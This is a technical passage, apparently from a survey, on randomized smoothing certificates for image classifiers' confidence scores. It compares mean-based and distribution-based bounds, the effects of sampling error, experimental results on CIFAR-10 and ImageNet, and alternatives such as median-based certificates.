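The sum falls short of the integral by at most the widest gap between neighboring levels, counting the gap between s_n and 1. For example, suppose the scores on noisy copies are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, so that their mean is 0.8. At r = 1, the integral is 0.696 and the mean-based bound is 0.437. The sum is 0.658 with four levels at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.691 with forty levels spaced 0.01 apart.

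Kumar and colleagues take a slightly different route, starting from a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma for events. For each level, they consider the region on one side of a plane perpendicular to the attack, on the side away from x′, and position the plane so that the region contains a share p_s of the noisy copies of x. The lemma then says that, among the noisy copies of x′, the share with a score of at least s is no smaller than the share in that region. (The published proof misprints the density ratio, dividing the new density by itself, although a reviewer had pointed out an error there.)

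The lemma doesn't assume a particular noise distribution. Only the last step, which turns the regions into values of Φ, requires Gaussian noise. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) extended the argument to binary data, where the noise flips entries at random. Each level is again a separate small problem with an exact solution. They apply the bound to conformity scores, which determine the labels that go into a prediction set.

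The theorem also covers scores between any two limits a and b. The lower bound then starts from a instead of 0:

f̄_k(x′) ≥ a + (s₁ − a) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_{s₁}(x)) − r) + Σ_{j=2}^{n} (s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_{s_j}(x)) − r)

Unlike the mean-based bound, this lower bound needs only a lower limit and not the upper limit b, because the shares p_s show directly how much of the mean comes from very large scores.

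### Three photographs with the same mean

The table compares three hypothetical photographs, each with a smoothed score of 0.8 for "cat". The bounds are for r = 1 and assume the distribution of scores is known exactly.

| Scores for "cat" on noisy copies | Smoothed score | Mean-based lower bound | Distribution-based lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all copies | 0.8 | 0.437 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 on 80%, 0.4 on 20% | 0.8 | 0.437 | 0.619 |
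| 1 on 80%, 0 on 20% | 0.8 | 0.437 | 0.437 |

If every copy scores 0.8, the share of copies reaching any level up to 0.8 is 1. A share of 1 stays at 1 under perturbation, so the bound is 0.8, the same as the original average.

With scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the levels up to 0.4 are safe for the same reason and contribute 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.9, the share of scores above each level is 0.8 and may drop to Φ(0.84 − 1) = 0.437. The bound is therefore 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.437 = 0.619.

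With scores of 1 and 0, the share is 0.8 at every level. It may drop to 0.437 at every level, so the bound is 0.437.

The mean-based bound is the same for these photographs. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that bounds of this kind depend only on the smoothed value and the radius, whatever the model or the input.

The largest possible loss in the average score is proportional to the distance between the two scores. In both the second and third rows, an attacker can reduce the share of high scores from 0.8 to 0.437. Each copy that changes from high to low loses half a point in the second row and a full point in the third, so the average can fall by up to 0.181 in the second row and 0.363 in the third.

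### The staircase worst case

For Gaussian noise, the bound is the best possible because one network reaches the minimum at every level at once. A separate worst case for each level would not prove this, since the minimums at levels 0.4 and 0.9, for example, might require different networks.

At each level, the worst arrangement puts the inputs whose scores reach that level on the side of a plane facing away from x′. These planes are all perpendicular to the line from x to x′, and a smaller share of inputs reaches each higher level, so the region for a higher level lies inside the region for any lower one. The regions therefore define a single function whose score decreases in steps along the line from x toward x′. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this function for three intermediate levels.

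For the photograph with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the staircase has two steps. If t is again the position along the line from x toward x′, the score is 0.9 up to t = 0.84σ and 0.4 beyond that. Around x, 80% of the copies lie on the higher step. After a move of length σ, only 43.7% do, so the new smoothed score is 0.437 × 0.9 + 0.563 × 0.4 = 0.619, which is exactly the bound. If the scores vary continuously, the steps become a smooth slope.

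The bound is tight, meaning that no higher bound could hold for every network with this distribution of scores at x, but a particular network's smoothed score may be much higher than the bound. Suppose the score is 0.9 in a slab centered on x, from t = −1.28σ to t = 1.28σ, and 0.4 on either side. The slab contains 80% of the noisy copies, so the distribution is the same as before. After x moves by σ in the worst direction, 60% of the copies are still in the slab, and the smoothed score is 0.70, compared with the bound of 0.619.

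*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) calls this kind of gap the underestimation of a certificate, defined as the difference between the perfect certificate for the given classifier and the value that holds for all classifiers with the same observed response to noise. In the slab example, the underestimation is 0.08. The shares p_s describe how often each score occurs around x but not where, so they are the same for the slab and the staircase.

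### Why the distribution-based bound is never lower

Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) write both bounds as optimization problems. The mean-based lower bound is the smallest value at x′ among all score functions that have the observed mean at x. The distribution-based bound is the smallest value at x′ among those that have the observed distribution at x. Any function with the observed distribution also has the observed mean, so the second minimum is over a subset of the functions considered in the first and cannot be lower.

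Convexity gives the same result and also shows when the two bounds are equal. Let

b(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r)

The slope of b at p is exp(r · Φ⁻¹(p) − r²/2), which increases with p, so b is convex, meaning its graph curves upward.

The slope at p is the density ratio on the plane that separates a share p of the noisy copies from the rest. As p increases, the plane moves toward x′, where the ratio is higher. At r = 1, the slope is 0.26 at p = 0.2 and 1.41 at p = 0.8, so an extra percentage point adds more than five times as much to the guarantee at p = 0.8 as at p = 0.2. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, prove that b is convex and increasing for other kinds of noise as well. They also give an intuitive argument based on filling regions in order of their density ratio.

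Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function over several values is at least the function of their average. Here the values are the shares p_s, averaged over all levels s from 0 to 1, and their average is the smoothed score. Therefore

∫₀¹ b(p_s(x)) ds ≥ b(∫₀¹ p_s(x) ds) = b(f̄_k(x))

The left side is the distribution-based bound and the right side is the mean-based bound.

For r > 0, the slope of b strictly increases, so the two sides are equal only if p_s is the same at every level between 0 and 1. The share of copies scoring at least 0.01 then equals the share scoring at least 0.99, so no copy scores in between. The same holds for any other pair of levels, so every score must be 0 or 1, as in the third row of the table. Softmax scores are always strictly between 0 and 1, so with exact knowledge of the distribution, the distribution-based bound is strictly higher for any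 softmax network. The difference is tiny if nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1.

This result requires exact knowledge of the score distribution. With only a few levels, the finite sum can fall below the mean-based bound. An example from the NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the novelty of averaging illustrates the problem. In it, 80% of the noisy copies score below 0.4 and all of them score below 0.6. The reviewer describes the worst case as a staircase with a score of 0.6 on the side near x and 0.4 on the side near x′.

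That staircase is correct if the scores lie just below 0.6 and just below 0.4, and the lower bound at r = 1 is then about 0.41. However, the two stated shares also fit a much worse network that scores 0.4 on 20% of the copies and 0 on the rest. The finite sum with levels 0.4 and 0.6 must also hold for that network, so it gives only 0.4 × Φ(−0.84 − 1) = 0.013. The mean-based bound for a smoothed score of 0.44 is 0.12, almost ten times higher.

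One can add more levels or use the mean as well. In this example, the scores can average nearly 0.44 only if almost all of them are close to the upper ends of their intervals, so adding the mean restores the bound of about 0.41. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) note that combining the mean with the distribution gives a provably tighter bound, but they use only the distribution. Estimating p_s from a finite number of noisy copies adds further error, even for the constant score.

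### A constant score of 0.55

Kumar and colleagues motivate their method with a classifier that gives its top class a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. The distribution-based bound is 0.55 at any radius, so the certified radius is unlimited. The mean-based bound must also hold if the scores are 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so it guarantees a smoothed score above one half only up to R = σΦ⁻¹(0.55) = 0.126σ, or 0.03 for σ = 0.25.

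The radius is unlimited because Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so noisy copies of x can land in any region of the input space, however rarely. If the score is 0.55 with probability exactly 1, it can't differ on any region of positive volume. The network must therefore give "cat" a score of 0.55 on essentially every input, including photographs of dogs, so no perturbation can change the smoothed score.

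A few low scores are enough to make the radius finite. Suppose the score is 0.55 on 99.9% of the noisy copies and 0 on the remaining 0.1%. The bound is then 0.55 × Φ(3.09 − r), which stays above one half up to r = 1.76, or R = 0.44 for σ = 0.25. If 1% of the scores are 0, the radius falls to 0.25. Both radii are still much larger than the mean-based radius, which is about 0.03 in each case. But they depend heavily on the rare low scores, since an attacker could move the input toward the region where those scores occur.

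### The upper bound

An attacker may also want to raise a score, for instance to make a wrong label look certain. The upper half of the mean-based bound, applied to v_s, gives

p_s(x′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_s(x)) + r)

Integrating over all levels gives the upper bound on the smoothed score:

f̄_k(x′) ≤ ∫₀¹ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_s(x)) + r) ds

With finitely many levels, one now rounds every score up to the next level so that the result remains valid. Scores below s₁ count as s₁, and scores of s_n or more count as 1. With s_{n+1} = 1, the sum is

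f̄_k(x′) ≤ s₁ + Σ_{j=1}^{n} (s_{j+1} − s_j) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_{s_j}(x)) + r)

The term s₁ is missing from the formula in an appendix by Emde and colleagues. Without it, a constant score of 0.8 and a single level at 0.5 would give an upper bound of 0.5, which is lower than the score itself. With it, the bound is 1, which is valid but uninformative because one level is too coarse.

The worst case is again a staircase, but this time the score rises in the direction of the attack. The function p ↦ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r) is concave, so Jensen's inequality works the other way and the distribution-based upper bound is never above the mean-based one. At r = 1, the three photographs with a smoothed score of 0.8 have these intervals:

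| Scores for "cat" on noisy copies | Mean-based interval | Distribution-based interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all copies | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.80 to 0.80 |
| 0.9 on 80%, 0.4 on 20% | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| 1 on 80%, 0 on 20% | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.44 to 0.97 |

Kumar and colleagues proved the upper bound but used only the lower one in their experiments. Emde and colleagues computed both bounds for 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, using several noise levels and radii. They report that the distribution-based intervals were uniformly narrower.

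### From a certified score to a certified label

As with the mean-based bound, a lower bound above one half for "cat" guarantees that "cat" has the highest smoothed score everywhere within the radius.

This condition is sufficient but often too strict when there are many classes. A class with a smoothed score of 0.4 can be far ahead of all its rivals if none of them has more than 0.1. Kumar and colleagues therefore also certify the margin, which is the difference between the score of class k and the highest score of any other class:

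m_k(x) = f_k(x) − max_{j≠k} f_j(x)

The margin lies between −1 and 1. It is positive where class k comes first and negative elsewhere. Let m̄_k(x) be its mean over noisy copies of x. For any rival class j,

f̄_k(x) − f̄_j(x) = E[f_k(x + η) − f_j(x + η)] ≥ E[m_k(x + η)] = m̄_k(x)

The inequality holds because the highest rival score on each copy is at least the score of class j. If the mean margin is positive, class k has a higher smoothed score than every rival, so k is the predicted class.

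Both bounds apply to the margin, with limits of −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1. Suppose the classes are cat, fox and dog. On 70% of the noisy copies, the scores are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and on the other 30% they are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The smoothed score for "cat" is 0.455, too low for the one-half condition. The margin is 0.20 on 70% of the copies and −0.05 on the rest, with a mean of 0.125. The distribution-based bound on the mean margin is

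−0.05 + 0.25 × Φ(0.52 − r)

The lower bound on the margin that uses the whole distribution of scores stays positive up to r = 1.37, so for σ = 0.25 it certifies the label "cat" within a radius of 0.34. The mean-based bound on the same margin certifies a radius of only 0.04.

If the distribution is known exactly, the margin never gives a smaller label radius than the one-half condition. The highest rival score is at most 1 − f_k(x), so the margin is at least 2f_k(x) − 1. The lower bound on the mean margin is therefore above zero whenever the lower bound on the smoothed score is above one half. With two classes, the margin equals 2f_k(x) − 1, so the two conditions give the same radius.

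A class can still be predicted when its mean margin is negative. Suppose "cat" always has a score of 0.40, while "fox" has 0.55 and "dog" 0.05 on half the copies, with the rivals' scores swapped on the other half. "Cat" has the highest smoothed score, 0.40 against 0.30 for each rival, but its margin is −0.15 on every copy, so it would also lose every vote. One can instead check that the lower bound on the smoothed score for "cat" is above the upper bound for each rival.

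The NeurIPS reviewer also objected that showing one bound on averaged scores beats another is no reason to average scores in the first place, and that the paper did not show that its method outperforms certificates based on votes. The table compares label radii for two classes and σ = 0.25, using exact distributions. The first three photographs also appeared in the earlier comparison of votes with the mean-based bound.

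| Scores for "cat" on noisy copies | Radius from votes | Mean-based radius | Distribution-based radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on 95%, 0.49 on 5% | 0.41 | 0.006 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 on 95%, 0.01 on 5% | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 on 60%, 0.45 on 40% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 0.51 on 95%, 0 on 5% | 0.41 | none | none |

In the first row, the distribution-based bound recovers all of the loss from switching from votes to averaged scores. In the third row, it certifies a radius more than six times as large as the one certified using votes.

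The last row supports the reviewer's objection. The majority vote is securely "cat", but the smoothed score for "cat" is 0.48, so averaging scores gives the label "fox", which the distribution-based bound certifies within a radius of 0.10. Neither method gives the larger radius for every photograph, and here they certify different labels. If only the label matters, the choice between votes and scores depends on the network and the data. But the purpose of averaging scores was to guarantee a value for the confidence score, which votes cannot do.

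## From formula to certificate: sampling, error and measured results

The smoothed score and the shares p_s are averages over infinitely many noisy copies, so a program can't compute them exactly for a deep network and must estimate them by running the network on a finite number of copies. If an estimate is too high by chance, the certified lower bound will be too high as well, so the program subtracts an allowance for sampling error before it applies either bound.

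### The procedure

Kumar and colleagues turn the distribution-based bound into a certificate in four steps.

1. Draw m noisy copies of the input, run the base network on each and record the score of the predicted class.
2. Sort the scores and choose n of them as the levels s₁, …, s_n, with equally many scores between neighboring levels.
3. For each level, take the observed share of copies that reach it and subtract an allowance ε. This gives a lower bound on the true share p_s.
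4. Put these lower bounds into the finite sum from the theorem and search for the largest R at which the sum is still above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

With 100,000 copies and ten levels, s₁ is the lowest score, s₂ is the 10,001st lowest, and so on. Spacing the levels by equal counts of scores places them where the scores are. If all scores lay between 0.85 and 0.95, most levels at fixed steps of 0.1 would fall where there are no scores.

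One reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper asked how the number of levels, n, affects the result. The published version explains the equal-count rule but has no experiment that varies n. The choice matters little, because extra levels need no further runs of the network and leave the allowance ε unchanged. For scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, with r = 1, m = 100,000 and α = 0.001, ten levels give a lower bound of 0.637, and using every score as a level gives 0.654. The exact distribution would give 0.696, so most of the gap between that and the ten-level bound comes from ε.

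Searching for R also takes little computation. The sum falls as R grows, so the program can test the midpoint of an interval, keep the half that contains the crossing point and repeat. Ten rounds narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001.

The program has to choose the predicted class before it sees the scores used for the bound. Otherwise it could choose a class that scored well in that batch by chance. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes how vote certificates avoid this by using two batches. A small first batch determines the top class, and a larger, fresh batch gives a lower bound on that class's vote share. If the bound is not above one half, the program abstains.

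### One allowance for every level

The allowance ε comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, a 1956 result on how far an observed distribution can stray from the true one. With probability at least 1 − α, the observed and true shares differ by at most

ε = √(ln(2/α) / (2m))

at every level at once. For m = 100,000 and α = 0.001, ε is 0.0062. If 80,000 of the copies score at least 0.9, the true share is therefore at least 0.7938. Because the inequality covers all levels together, the program may choose the levels after seeing the scores.

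The weakness of the DKW inequality is that it subtracts the same amount from the measured share of copies at every score level, even levels that every sampled copy reached. Suppose all 100,000 sampled copies of a photograph score 0.55 for "cat". The inequality still allows up to 0.62% of all possible noisy copies to score 0. That has little effect on the bound at x, but an attacker can move the input toward the region where those copies might lie. Their share could then rise to 6.7% at r = 1 and 31% at r = 2.

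The lower bound for this photograph is

0.55 × Φ(2.50 − r)

which stays above one half up to r = 1.17. For σ = 0.25, that is a radius of 0.29. With exact knowledge of the distribution, the radius was unlimited. The mean-based bound on the same samples certifies only 0.03, so the distribution is still worth about a factor of ten here.

Even if every copy scored 1 (softmax scores can come arbitrarily close), the bound would be Φ(2.50 − r), which falls to one half at R = 0.63. Unanimous votes give a radius of 0.95 with the same number of copies. The table shows how these radii grow with the sample size for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. In the two score columns, the radius is the distance within which the smoothed score stays above one half.

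| Noisy copies | Every score 0.55 (DKW) | Every score 1 (DKW) | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.09 |

A thousand unanimous votes give about as strong a certificate as 100,000 perfect scores bounded with the DKW inequality. Sampling ten times as many noisy copies adds only about 0.1 to the certified radius.

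The largest radius that can be certified shrinks as the score threshold rises. With 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, no image can have a smoothed score certified above 0.8 beyond a radius of 0.42, or above 0.9 beyond a radius of 0.31.

The loss is smaller when the scores vary. For the photograph with scores of 0.9 on 80% of the copies and 0.4 on the rest, the exact lower bound at r = 1 is 0.619 and the sampled bound is about 0.588. Nearly all the difference comes from the levels up to 0.4, which every copy reaches.

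### Hoeffding, Bernstein and exact binomial bounds

The mean-based bound has to allow for sampling error only in the average score. Kumar and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which for scores between 0 and 1 subtracts √(ln(1/α)/(2m)), here 0.0059, from the sample average. They chose it because this amount is almost the same as ε, so comparing the two certificates mainly measures the value of knowing the distribution.

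Hoeffding's inequality takes no account of how much the scores vary. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, recommend the empirical Bernstein inequality when the variance is low. With S for the sample variance, it subtracts

√(2S · ln(2/α) / m) + 7 · ln(2/α) / (3(m − 1))

If all the scores are identical, S = 0 and the allowance is 0.00018, about 1/33 of Hoeffding's. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the allowance is 0.0014. Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller allowance only when the standard deviation exceeds about 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1.

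Delattre and colleagues also relate the variance to how sharply the network's score changes. If the score never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves, its variance over noisy copies is at most σ²L². A network whose score changes less sharply therefore needs fewer samples for the same precision.

Votes allow an exact calculation because the number of votes for a class follows a binomial distribution. The standard method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose lower limit p is the vote share at which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is α. For m unanimous votes, p^m = α, which gives the share of 0.99993 used to calculate the ceiling of 0.95. The allowance is 0.00007, about ninety times smaller than ε.

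This interval is the shortest possible without extra randomness, but Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that it is still too cautious when the true share is close to 1. He shortens it by including one uniformly distributed random number in the calculation. For unanimous votes, this typically raises the radius from 0.95 to 0.96. In one case out of a thousand, the lower limit becomes 1 and the radius unlimited. The guarantee still holds because α = 0.001 allows for an error that rare.

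Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, reports much larger gains from estimating the top two vote shares jointly. On CIFAR-10, the standard intervals certify 58% of the images at a radius of 2.5 and none from 3.0 on, while the new method certifies 54% at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5 (all radii are in rescaled units). Joint estimation can avoid dividing α between two intervals, but this raises the largest certifiable radius only slightly, so a constant 54% far beyond that limit is more likely to be an error than an improvement.

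The exact calculation can help with scores too. For one fixed level, each copy's score either reaches the level or doesn't, so the number that do is again binomial. One could fix 100 levels before drawing the copies and compute a Clopper-Pearson limit for each, allowing each a failure probability of α/100. The next table compares the radii for 100,000 copies, σ = 0.25 and a threshold of one half.

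| Certificate | Every score 0.55 | Every score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-based, Hoeffding | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Mean-based, empirical Bernstein | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Distribution-based, DKW | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Distribution-based, exact binomial at 100 levels | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Votes, exact binomial (label only) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Using exact binomial limits doubles the radius for the constant score of 0.55. Much of the distribution-based certificate's loss from sampling therefore comes from the choice of inequality, not the bound itself.

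### The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested both bounds on Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They used the same noise level for certification as for training, σ = 0.25 in the main experiments and σ = 0.50 in the appendix. Every certificate used 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. They measured certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images with a correct predicted label and a lower bound above a chosen threshold. They repeated this for several thresholds on the smoothed score and on the mean margin.

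The distribution-based certificate had the higher certified accuracy. Kumar and colleagues call the improvement significant and give a radius of 0.25 as an example. They published the results as curves without a table of values, so the direction of the improvement is clearer than its size. A large gain at that radius is plausible. With σ = 0.25, the radius corresponds to r = 1, where knowing the distribution raised the lower bound for a constant score of 0.8 from 0.44 to 0.80, or to about 0.75 with 100,000 samples.

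When the aim was only to certify the label, requiring a margin above zero certified slightly more images than requiring a smoothed score above one half. For example, if "cat" scores 0.40 on every copy and its strongest rival scores 0.10, the margin condition certifies the label up to R = 0.44, while the one-half condition certifies nothing.

In the appendix, Kumar and colleagues checked whether Hoeffding's inequality had put the mean-based bound at a disadvantage. They removed that bound's allowance for sampling error and used the raw sample average, which no valid lower limit could exceed. The distribution-based certificate kept its full allowance. Although this test favors the mean-based bound, its curves still stayed mostly below the distribution-based curves for both the score and the margin on the CIFAR-10 networks they tried.

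The appendix is right that the distribution-based method mostly gives the larger radius, but wrong to claim that it does so however tight the other bound is. For σ = 0.25 and a threshold of one half, the distribution-based radius can't exceed 0.63. The idealized mean-based radius is larger for any image whose average score is above 0.994. An actual mean-based certificate can also be larger, since the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a radius of 0.89 when the score is always 1. A program could compute both certificates with a failure probability of α/2 each and report the larger radius.

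### Do average scores beat votes?

These experiments compare two ways of certifying an average score. A reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper noted that it lacked a comparison with votes, and the published version did not add one. The comparison would have been easy to make, because a margin above zero certifies the label. The paper could have shown the curve for that threshold next to the vote-based one, with the same networks, m and α.

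At σ = 0.25, the DKW ceiling rules out any score or margin certificate beyond a radius of 0.63, whatever the scores, while votes can still certify images up to 0.95. Below a radius of 0.63, the result depends on the scores. The table shows the effect of sampling on three hypothetical photographs from the earlier comparison, again for two classes.

| Scores for "cat" on noisy copies | Votes, exact | Votes, 100,000 copies | Distribution-based, exact | Distribution-based, 100,000 copies |
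|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on 95%, 0.49 on 5% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 on 95%, 0.01 on 5% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 on 60%, 0.45 on 40% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Sampling barely changes the vote radii. In the first row, it removes most of the distribution-based radius, because the smoothed score is only 0.509 and the allowance for sampling error takes away much of its margin over one half. In the third row, scores keep a fivefold advantage, but the paper doesn't report how common such images are.

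Later evidence is only suggestive. Delattre and colleagues (2023) average scores, use the empirical Bernstein inequality and report better certified accuracy than the leading methods of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But they also changed the formula that turns logits into scores and used additional limits on the slope of the smoothed classifier, so the improvement could come from any of these changes. Their method also does not use the distribution of scores. The reviewer's objection therefore still stands for labels.

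### What the failure probability covers

The failure probability α refers to the random draw of noisy copies for one input. If one repeated the procedure many times on the same photograph, at most a fraction α of the runs would give a certificate that the true distribution does not support. A certificate that has already been computed is either valid or not, and Voráček stresses that a confidence interval guarantees nothing about such an individual result.

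With α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images may contain about ten invalid certificates. Dividing α by 10,000 keeps the chance of even one invalid certificate below 0.001. This raises ε only from 0.0062 to 0.0092, because ε depends on α only through its logarithm.

α does not account for the chance that the label is wrong. A photograph of a dog with a score of 0.95 for "cat" can have a valid certificate. α also does not cover the error in a score that a deployed system displays, because the guarantee applies to the exact smoothed score at the changed input. If the system estimates this score from 1,000 fresh copies, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of 0.059 or more to at most one in a thousand in each direction.

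A certificate that combines several estimates has to divide α among them. The label radius of Cohen and colleagues, for example, can use separate estimates for the top class and the runner-up, which helps when the top class has less than half the votes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, show that with c classes each interval needs a failure probability of α/c, not α/2, because the samples determine which class is the runner-up. They find the mistake of dividing by two in earlier papers, including Voráček's, though his main results use only the top class and need no division.

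For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the correction lowers the ceiling for unanimous votes from 0.95 to 0.91. Delattre and colleagues recover most of this loss by using a first batch of copies to sort the classes into a few groups, such as the top class, the runner-up and all the rest. With three groups, the ceiling is 0.94. Kumar and colleagues' margin avoids the problem because it reduces each copy to a single number and so needs only one DKW allowance.

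All these guarantees assume that the noise is Gaussian and the copies are independent. Computers generate such noise with deterministic algorithms, and a flawed or compromised generator invalidates the calculation without changing α. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, 2023) found that bad randomness can make robustness look much larger or smaller than it is, and that standard randomness tests may not detect the fault.

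### The cost of 100,000 runs

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate that certifying one ImageNet image takes about 110 seconds on a single graphics processor, based on measurements by Cohen and colleagues. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 hours. A confidence certificate needs the same number of network runs, so it takes about as long.

Many inputs don't need the full sample. It may be clear after ten copies that an image will miss the required radius, in which case the other 99,990 runs are wasted. But if an image narrowly misses the threshold after 100,000 copies, the program can't draw more and test again, because the first test has used up all of α. Voráček solves both problems with confidence sequences, which remain valid however often one checks them. In one version, the program checks after 2, 4, 8 and so on copies, with a failure probability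 of α/(k(k + 1)) allowed for the check after 2^k copies. These amounts add up to α, so the program can stop as soon as the answer is clear. Horváth and colleagues use a similar scheme with a few fixed stages for a radius chosen in advance, and report needing up to 55 times fewer samples.

Horváth and colleagues also improve the base network by averaging the logits of several networks trained from different random starting points. The average varies less under noise, which raises the true vote share of the top class, whereas taking more samples only brings the estimate closer to that share. Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks increased the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over their best member, but each noisy copy must then be run through several networks.

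In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) aim to avoid most of the noisy runs at certification time, but only for label certificates. They approximate the network near the input by a linear function, use it to calculate an approximate distribution of the class scores under noise, and draw samples from that distribution instead of running the network. They report nearly ten times less computation per image, up to 494 times faster certification on small devices, and stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing.

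The Clopper-Pearson interval that Lin and colleagues use covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behavior. They call the result a formal guarantee and offer a theoretical justification, but the linear approximation assumes small noise, and the noise on a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14. Without a proven limit on the approximation error, the larger radii could be overestimates.

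Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. On held-out images, they measure how far its predictions exceed the sampled lower limits and choose a fixed deduction that covers nearly all cases. With this deduction, one run of the second network gives a radius. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 queries the method's total computation, including the initial work, fell below that of sampling. The guarantee holds on average for new images that resemble the held-out ones. It applies to the smoothed classifier, although users see the second network's label. The two labels agree with high probability on an unaltered image with a positive radius, but the proof doesn't rule out that a small change to the image could change the second network's label.

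Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) cover altered inputs. They use a quick test to decide whether to trust a label, and they use unlabeled images to set how strict it is. This limits how often the test approves an input whose label an attacker has changed. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 and a limit of 5%, the ordinary certificate approved 70% of the images with 2,000 runs each. The quick test approved 56% with 51 runs each, 50 of them to determine the label. When the ordinary certificate was run on every image the quick test had rejected, the two together approved 72% with an average of 829 runs. The 5% limit is an average over all inputs and over the images used to set the strictness, so the errors may be concentrated in one class, and an individual image no longer has its own guarantee.

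## Medians, gradients and a second noise level as other things to observe around the input

Running a network on noisy copies of an input x gives the distribution of its scores. The same runs also show whether the low scores lie on one side of x or all around it, and some runs can use noise of a different strength. Researchers have built certificates from each of these measurements, mostly for labels.

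### One minimization problem

The mean-based and distribution-based bounds both find the lowest smoothed score possible at x′ among all functions that fit the measurements at x. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, write such certificates in a general form. Let h be any function from inputs to [0, 1], and let A₁, …, A_k be the quantities measured at x. Then

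lower bound at x′ = min E[h(x′ + η)] over all h with A_i(h) = A_i(f) for i = 1, …, k

The mean-based bound uses only the mean, while the distribution-based bound uses the shares p_s at all levels. Any further measurement also narrows the set of functions consistent with the measurements, so it never lowers the bound, and it raises the bound only if it rules out the previous worst case.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that under Gaussian noise, the smoothed score and all its derivatives at x determine its value at every other input, so measuring all of them would make the bound exact. But no program can measure infinitely many derivatives, and each extra measurement uses part of the failure probability α and sometimes part of the noisy copies. An extra measurement can therefore lower the certificate even if it would raise the bound computed from exact values.

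### Medians and other percentiles

Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replace the mean of the outputs with their median or another percentile. Let M_q(x) be the value that a share q of the outputs on noisy copies of x do not exceed. For every x′ within distance R of x, and with r = R/σ,

M_a(x) ≤ M_q(x′) ≤ M_b(x), where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r)

For the median at r = 1, a is 0.16 and b is 0.84, so the median at x′ lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles at x.

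The proof applies the mean-based bound to one threshold at a time, as for the distribution-based bound, so the outputs need no limits.

Suppose a network outputs 5 on 99% of the noisy copies and 10,000 on the other 1%. The mean is about 105. At r = 1, the share of extreme outputs can rise to 9.2%, which would raise the mean to about 930. The median stays at 5 up to r = 2.33.

For confidence scores, sampling error also reduces the certified radius less for the median than for the mean. If all 100,000 sampled copies score 0.55 for "cat" and α = 0.001, at most 0.007% of all noisy copies can score lower. An attacker needs r = 3.81 to raise that share to one half, so for σ = 0.25 the median score is at least 0.55 up to a radius of 0.95. The sampled distribution-based certificate kept the mean above one half only up to 0.29. A median above one half also guarantees that "cat" wins the majority vote,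 apart from exact ties, because at least half of the copies vote for it.

However, the median can be high even when many scores are low. If "cat" scores 0.9 on 60% of the copies and 0 on the rest, the median is 0.9 and the mean is 0.54. The guaranteed median can also drop suddenly as r grows. If "cat" scores 0.9 on 80% of the copies and 0.4 on the rest, the guaranteed median is 0.9 up to r = 0.84 and 0.4 beyond that. The guaranteed mean falls gradually, to 0.72 at r = 0.5 and 0.62 at r = 1.

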